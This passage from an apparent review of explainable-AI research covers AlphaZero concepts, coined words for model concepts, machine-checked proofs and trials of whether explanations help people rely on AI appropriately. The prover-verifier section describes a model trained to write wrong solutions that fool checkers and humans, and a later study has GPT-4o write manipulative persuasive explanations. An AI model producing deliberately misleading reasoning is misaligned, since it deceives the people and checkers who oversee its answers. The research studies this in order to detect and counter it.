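Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

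| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. Several moves later, White gave up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad trade, and had the better position. Without the advanced pawn, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. On new puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's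 score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

The improvement is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers used random positions as a comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters, so it's unclear whether the players learned a particular concept or learned to expect AlphaZero's style. A solution also counted as "correct" when it matched AlphaZero's own move, so the puzzles measured simulatability, and the players became better at predicting the program.

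Being able to predict AlphaZero's moves doesn't mean being able to state its reasons. The researchers describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats to improve the placing of White's pieces, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. The grandmaster may have learned it through practice, without a definition, as people learn many skills. Learning this way gets around the dilemma for someone who wants to play better chess, but it doesn't help a refused loan applicant. She needs grounds that she can put to someone else, and she can hardly spend weeks training on other people's loan files to get a feel for the model.

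The filters also selected concepts that another network could learn from a few examples. The study provides no evidence that anyone could be taught the other 97.6 per cent of candidates, some of which may be just noise.

### New words for a machine's concepts

Chess players didn't need names for AlphaZero's concepts because they could study positions, but in most fields people need to talk about a concept to use it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should coin new words for the concepts that people and machines don't share. They think familiar words encourage researchers to see human ideas in a network. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new word would have reminded them that the unit probably differs from human sentiment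 in ways they hadn't discovered.

One objection is that existing language is enough, since a longer description can always replace a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but ask readers to imagine describing a house each time instead of saying "house". Short words also combine, as in "houseboat". Another objection is that machines will come to share our concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between machines' concepts and ours may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but is likely to widen once machines can do things that people can't.

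The researchers create such a word by adding it to a language model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. They made one for the kind of response that the model Gemma rates highly, training it on the answers Gemma had rated highest and lowest. When asked for an "extremely good" recipe in this new sense, Gemma wrote effusively. When asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused to give a recipe at all, which was consistent with its tendency to rate refusals low. But the new word had only a modest effect on the ratings, with Gemma giving its "extremely good" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

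A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked models to explain such words in English. The researchers checked each explanation by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. They used seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words moved the model 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. Gemma's longer descriptions of the words moved it 83 per cent of the way, but the first synonyms it offered moved it only 25 per cent.

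Gemma, a language model, had learned a new word for single-sentence answers and listed "lack" as one of its synonyms. To an English speaker, "give me a lack answer" means nothing. When the researchers tried it, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never learned the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. "Lack" was a partly accurate description of the new word's effect on Gemma, but no person could have understood the description without running the experiment.

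Once someone has run it, people can learn what "lack" does, just as they learn foreign words. The method works less well for concepts that no person has noticed. The researchers chose most of these concepts themselves and knew what they were looking for. If a word stood for something no person had noticed, someone would have to study its effects before anyone could use it in an argument.

### Checking a proof that nobody understands

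People can sometimes trust a result without knowing how a network found it, because they can check the result itself. One of the clearest cases came from mathematics in 2026 and concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n statements can each be made true or false so that a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" is met. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some number c above 1 such that no method can solve every case in fewer than about cⁿ steps. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis, which means that for any c above 1, however close to 1, some method is faster.

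The refutation came with a proof that Lean had checked, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lean is a program that reads proofs in a formal language and accepts one only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps. Lean applies the same rules whether a person, a network or a random process produced the proof. Mathematicians still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intend, but that is far less work than checking the whole argument.

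This avoids the dilemma by separating the proof from the process that found it. The proof's steps establish the conclusion by themselves, so the proof is transparent reasoning even if it isn't faithful to how the network found it. The network's activations may still be opaque, and its chain of thought may leave out how it reached the main idea.

A proof can be correct without showing people why the theorem is true. Philosophers discussed this long before language models. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof reduced the problem to a long list of arrangements, and a computer had to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that a mathematician can survey a traditional proof from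 beginning to end. Accepting this one meant trusting the computer, and that trust rests on experience, like trust in a laboratory instrument.

Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who starts announcing results by saying that the proof is too long to include but that he has checked it. His colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, and is better only because people have independent evidence that computers work. Proof checkers supply more evidence of this kind. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-colour proof that a proof checker could verify in full. People could use a checker to confirm a proof like Simon's instead of taking his word for it, but they still may not understand his reasoning.

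In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They regard solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests that understanding can soon follow a solution, since researchers posted simpler proofs within days. It is much easier to look for a better proof when you know the result is true and have one proof to take apart. But somebody still has to do that work, and some machine-made proofs may have no short version.

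Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were right. The researchers rewarded the prover in some rounds for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in others for wrong solutions that convinced it, so that the verifier could learn to detect deception.

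Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to judge for people with limited time. Training it against the verifier made correct solutions easier for them to confirm, but accuracy rose only about half as much. People also became worse at catching errors in solutions the prover had designed to mislead them. A legible solution is therefore easier to check only if its writer isn't trying to hide a mistake, or if the checker is as reliable as Lean.

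### Why a loan or a diagnosis has no such checker

A theorem follows from its axioms, so the proof contains everything a checker needs. A 31 per cent chance of default doesn't follow from an applicant's file in this way. Nobody can deduce from her file what she will do next year, because two people with identical files may behave differently. Software could verify that the bank had copied her income correctly and applied its limit of 25 per cent, but not the estimate that the bank compared with that limit.

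The other way to check a prediction is to wait for the outcome, but one outcome is weak evidence. If she repaid, a 31 per cent estimate of her risk of default could still have been right, because 69 in 100 similar applicants would be expected to repay. The bank won't find out whether she would have repaid, because it refused her the loan. Doctors have a similar problem when they treat a patient based on a diagnosis and the treatment changes the outcome, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. A biopsy can settle some diagnoses, but a hospital that had to confirm every answer this way would gain little from the network.

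When many outcomes are known, a track record can replace checking each case. Beisbart cites AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has made more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are very accurate. He thinks this record justifies believing the network's next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. But good average accuracy doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

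A correct prediction isn't enough to make refusing a loan lawful. A proof is valid however its author found it, but a bank that relied on an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for her ethnicity has treated her unlawfully even if she would have defaulted. Checking whether the prediction was correct can't reveal that.

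## Do explanations help people decide better and trust appropriately?

When nobody can check a neural network's prediction from the applicant's file alone, a bank may let a loan officer decide whether to accept or overrule it. Explanations are meant to help the officer decide. Whether they do depends as much on the officer's behaviour as on the network, so researchers run trials with people.

### How researchers test usefulness

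In a typical trial, people make a series of decisions whose correct answers the researchers know. One group works unaided, another sees an AI's prediction for each case, and a third sees the prediction with an explanation. To find out what the explanation added, researchers have to compare the third group with the second. Suppose that loan officers judging old applications are right 60 per cent of the time unaided, 70 per cent with the prediction, and 71 per cent with the prediction and an explanation. The explainable system raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, but ten of those points came from the prediction and one from the explanation.

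The network's accuracy matters too. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the officers would have done better by always following its advice. An explanation that only made them follow the advice more often would raise their score without improving their judgement, and with a poor network the same explanation would lower their score. Researchers therefore look separately at how people respond to right and wrong advice.

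| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Overreliance* is following a system's advice when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* is following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong if it widens the gap between how often they follow each. Agreement with the system is only a rough measure of reliance, because someone who would have made the same mistake unaided also counts as following wrong advice. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people for a rating, and people can report more trust without making better decisions.

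### What an effect of 0.09 means

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in which people had to choose between set answers. The tasks differed, so he expressed each result as a standardised difference:

d = (average score with explanations − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation

People with AI predictions and explanations did better than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical participant's score lies from the group's average. In a comparison involving 7,706 participants, people with both predictions and explanations did better than people with predictions alone by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

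Suppose people who see only the AI's predictions are right 70 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. An effect of 0.09 would raise the average to 70.9 per cent. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would then do better than about 54 per cent of the people without them, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. An effect of 0.52 would raise the average by 5.2 points, and the average person with explanations would do better than 70 per cent of those without them. Even a gain of 0.9 points would mean 90 more correct decisions in every 10,000.

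Even that gain may be an overestimate. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias with a standard checklist for randomised trials, which covers, for example, whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The last figure was not statistically significant, and its interval ran from −0.04 to 0.14, so the low-risk studies are compatible with a slight harm as well as a small benefit.

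The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. According to Miller's survey, people prefer contrastive explanations. Counterfactuals are closer to these than attributions are, but they did not lead to better decisions. The estimate for counterfactuals is imprecise, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.21.

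The effect varied somewhat between studies, with benefits in some and harms in others, but five unusual estimates out of 68 produced most of this variation, and removing them left the average at 0.10. Haag's analysis mostly covers post-hoc explanations and measures only accuracy. It leaves out experiments in which people saw the explanation after deciding, so that they could learn from it for the next case. It therefore doesn't show whether explanations save time or teach people anything.

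### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Explanations might help mainly when a prediction is bad, because a person given a good prediction has little room to improve. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this idea, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. In the test, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read short descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

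Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map with each prediction.

| Model | No AI (%) | Prediction alone (%) | Prediction and heat map (%) |
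|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Biased | 73.0 | 61.7 | 63.9 |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing heat maps reduced that loss by about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2).

These heat maps were informative. For one patient who did not have pneumonia, the biased model's map left the lungs dark and highlighted the bones, whose density changes with age. The researchers had built in age as a shortcut, and the map showed the model using it, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Students in the experiment with the wolf classifier noticed the snow, but they had taken a machine learning course and their task was to judge the classifier, whereas a clinician has to diagnose the patient. To benefit from the map, the clinician must also know that bone density indicates age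 and suspect that the model is using it.

This result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In this trial, clinicians saw images of the model's faulty logic, but this did not protect their patients. Even if clinicians had recognised that the model was relying on the wrong part of an image, they would not have learned what was wrong with the patient. At best, they would have returned to the 73 per cent they achieved unaided.

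### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

Perhaps heat maps are just a poor way to explain a diagnosis to a doctor. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that gives reasons dermatologists use themselves. It searches a magnified photograph of the skin for named features, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a mole. If it finds at least two features typical of melanoma, it diagnoses melanoma. It then names each feature it found and outlines where it is. This is a kind of concept bottleneck, since the diagnosis follows from the named features.

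By one measure, the system's reasons were about as similar to a clinician's as another clinician's were. Chanda and colleagues asked clinicians to choose from the same list of features as the system and scored the overlap between choices from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Two clinicians looking at the same image scored 0.28 on average, and a clinician and the system scored 0.27.

The clinicians were right 66.2 per cent of the time unaided, 72.3 per cent when they saw the system's diagnosis and 73.2 per cent when they also saw its reasons. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. But seeing the reasons raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 per cent and their trust in the system by about 18 per cent. GPT-4's explanations also made the people who tried to predict its answers much surer but hardly more accurate. An illusion of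 explanatory depth may contribute, because a clinician who recognises every term in an explanation can easily feel that she has checked it.

More trust is desirable only if the system is trustworthy. When clinicians saw the system's reasons, their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0 to 67.9 per cent. Chance could explain this increase, but there is no sign that the reasons helped them catch mistakes. Clinicians who rarely used this method of examining skin lost the most accuracy when shown the reasons, while those who took part in scientific discussions of the method became more accurate.

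A second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. The researchers used a more accurate version of the system and showed only the reason it was most confident about, because they suspected that the long lists in the first study had been confusing. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 per cent with the diagnosis alone to 82.7 per cent with the explanation, a statistically significant increase.

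Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so a gain of 2.8 percentage points is less than half an image per person. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone judged the images first with the diagnosis alone and later with the explanation, so some of the gain could come from seeing the images a second time. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, though the evidence for this comes from radiology. A trial in which half of the dermatologists saw the explanations first would have settled whether the order mattered. Among the 25 people whose eye movements the researchers recorded with an eye tracker, the gain was 2.3 points and not significant, but that group was small.

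Eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined an image more closely when they disagreed with the system. Without explanations, their gaze stopped at an average of 19.6 places when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. Disagreement therefore seems to prompt a closer look with or without an explanation. The danger is that when the dermatologist and the system make the same mistake, nothing prompts her to look more closely.

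Named features may still be better than heat maps. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several studies, explanations based on concepts or similar cases improved both clinicians' opinions and more objective measures. Attributions more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence "methodologically fragile", and Haag found no reliable difference between types of explanation. The reviewers also excluded 90 papers after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

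### Written reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience, to diagnose 20 published cases each. The radiologists saw a short description and one or more scans for each case, and answered in free text. One group had no AI. The others received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

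The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group given only a diagnosis. The 7.2-point difference measures the effect of the explanation, and its interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true benefit could be very small or very large. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, this difference fell to 7.0 points and was just short of statistical significance.

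The groups also received different advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised the share of cases it diagnosed correctly from 75 to 80 per cent, so a radiologist who simply copied the advice would gain five percentage points. To remove this advantage, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which GPT-4's output was right in every format or wrong in every format. On those cases, the reasoning brought no significant benefit. They point out that this also discards the cases where advice could make the most difference, and in another analysis, which adjusted statistically for whether the output was correct, the group shown the reasoning still did better. The trial is good evidence that asking the model to reason made the whole arrangement work better, but much weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helped.

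Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong advice don't support their view that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time when it came with reasoning. Without reasoning, they followed it 25.0 or 30.6 per cent of the time, depending on whether the few words that accompanied it were correct. They followed correct advice 91 to 94 per cent of the time with reasoning and 81 to 90 per cent without. If these figures are representative, the reasoning made radiologists more likely to accept correct advice but didn't help them reject wrong advice.

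The list of five diagnoses produced the most overreliance. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63 to 80 per cent of the time. These rates depend on few cases, since GPT-4 was wrong about four of the 20 when it gave its reasoning, five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven when it gave the list. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that explanations work better when they resemble human thinking, because doctors ordinarily compare several possible diagnoses and are taught to do so to avoid settling on an answer too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

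### Following right answers and wrong ones

Doctors can weigh a machine's advice against their training, but people usually ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, links to sources, both or neither.

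The explanations in this experiment gave reasons for believing the answer and didn't claim to describe how the model had reached it. The two middle columns of the table show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two follow from them. If a system is right in a share p of cases, and people follow right answers at a rate a and wrong ones at a rate b, then on yes-or-no questions

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

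| Theta's response | Followed when right (%) | Followed when wrong (%) | Correct if Theta is right 50% of the time (%) | Correct if Theta is right 90% of the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers sounded more likely. As a result, people followed answers given without explanations or sources more often when those answers were wrong. Adding an explanation made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. The increase was larger for right answers, so explanations helped somewhat, but they also made overreliance worse. Sources increased agreement with right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced agreement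 with wrong answers by ten percentage points.

Whether explanations or sources are better depends on the system's accuracy. With Theta, which was right 50 per cent of the time, people did best with sources alone. If they responded in the same way to a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would do better with explanations than with sources, because there would be few wrong answers to catch. The two would be equally good at an accuracy of about 75 per cent. A company that measures only its users' average success could therefore conclude that explanations work, even though its users had become more likely to accept any given mistake by the system.

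Of the 12 explanations that argued for a wrong answer, three contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil argued for yes, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still followed the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it did not. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

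In 189 of 308 cases, the participant opened none of the source links. Participants who opened a link were right more often when Theta was wrong than those who did not (37.0 per cent against 24.2), but they may have been more careful to begin with. Many participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. Invented or irrelevant links might be just as reassuring, even though readers could not use them to check the answer.

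### Does a conversation help?

Miller described explanation as social, and a chatbot, unlike a heat map, can in principle let a user ask about the part she doubts. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while working through questions with ChatGPT, sending as many messages as they liked. Some noticed that it changed its answer between messages, which they couldn't have seen in a single reply, and trusted it less.

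But conversation helps people catch wrong answers only if they keep asking questions. In the main experiment, 65.3 per cent of participants said they would be likely to ask Theta a follow-up question when it gave a wrong answer without an explanation, compared with 27.6 per cent when it gave one with an explanation. Explanations made people more satisfied with wrong answers, and so less inclined to ask a question that might have exposed the error.

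Conversation may also mislead people about what an explanation is. Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's replies at least partly described how it had arrived at its answers. Sources encouraged this belief in some, and step-by-step solutions to maths problems encouraged it in others. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected it outright. A fourth, who shared their view, said that the replies describe how "a normal person would reach the answer", which is true of Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59.

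### Stories that persuade

Fluent explanations are also easy to make persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Participants saw a table of facts, such as the student's absences and weekly hours of study, and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76 per cent of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations appeared word by word to encourage people to read them.

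None of the explanations improved accuracy. People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and somewhat more often with a mildly persuasive one. They complied less and took longer with the most extreme version, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, perhaps because they found it unconvincing.

People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones, so the added reliance did not improve accuracy. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy. But it is consistent with Kim's finding and with the prototype network study in which participants found most explanations of wrong predictions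 convincing.

The neutral explanations increased reliance about as much as the persuasive ones, perhaps because a paragraph of relevant facts that ends in a conclusion is already an argument for that conclusion.

### Can the reader check the answer?

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have proposed that explanations help only when they let a person verify the AI's answer, which would help make sense of these trials. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues add that people will check an answer if doing so is easy enough to be worthwhile, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking easier.

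Suppose a program says that the way out of a maze is exit B. A score for the importance of each wall wouldn't help someone check whether this is true, but a line drawn from the entrance to exit B would let them check it in seconds. Like the machine-made proofs that Lean checks, this kind of explanation can be verified even if it isn't faithful to how the network reached its answer.

The hypothesis fits several of the results. People could check the contradictory explanation about Brazil with simple division, and they followed it less. Links let readers look up a fact, but those who opened one spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1), which may be why most people didn't open any. The facts in the table don't determine whether a student passed, so no explanation could let a reader verify that result, and the explanations brought no gain. Readers could use the heat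 map over a patient's bones to discredit the model's prediction, but not to confirm a diagnosis.

The medical trials with more detailed explanations are harder to reconcile with this account. A dermatologist who reads "black dots near the edge" can check the outlined area for the dots. This should have helped, but it added only 0.9 and 2.8 percentage points in the two studies. The reason may be that confirming the dots doesn't confirm melanoma, since harmless moles can share features with dangerous ones. Radiologists could likewise compare each step of written reasoning with the scan, but they didn't reject more wrong diagnoses when they had the reasoning.

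That result counts against either the hypothesis or the assumption that reasoning in prose is easy to verify, and it is unclear which. If researchers decide whether an explanation was verifiable only after seeing whether it helped, no result can refute the hypothesis. A better test would have one group of people rate how easily each explanation lets them confirm the answer, and another group make decisions using the explanations. The hypothesis would then predict in advance which explanations reduce overreliance.

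A loan officer can check a debt figure against the applicant's file, but not the claim that debts of that size make this applicant likely to default. If an explanation includes both, she may trust the claim more than she should because she can verify the figure.

### Learning from results

People who can't verify an answer when they see it may still find out later whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, asked whether this kind of feedback changes the value of explanations. They went back to 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In a typical study, people had no practice, made about 30 decisions and never learned which were correct. Only ten studies included groups that got this feedback.

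Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people working with AI to that of whichever was better alone. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference. The researchers interpret this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can learn from results how reliable the AI is.

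The evidence is indirect because none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for such differences one at a time and the result stayed in the same direction, but they say that only an experiment could establish the cause. The positive figure also comes from only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback.

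The trial by Marusich and colleagues is a partial counterexample. Its participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, and the explanations still didn't improve their accuracy. Twenty decisions after a short practice may be too few to learn from. A more basic problem is that feedback can teach people to recognise bad advice only if the explanations of right and wrong predictions differ visibly. Users of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system could learn to distrust highlighted punctuation because it appeared only with wrong decisions, but GPT-4o could write an equally sensible paragraph about why a student would pass whether or not the student did.

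Feedback is also easier to arrange in an experiment than at work. A dermatologist who sends a mole for biopsy learns whether it was cancerous, but she may never hear about a melanoma she mistook for a harmless mole. A loan officer may wait years to see whether an approved applicant repays. The bank could train its officers on old applications with known outcomes, but those would include only applicants it had lent to.
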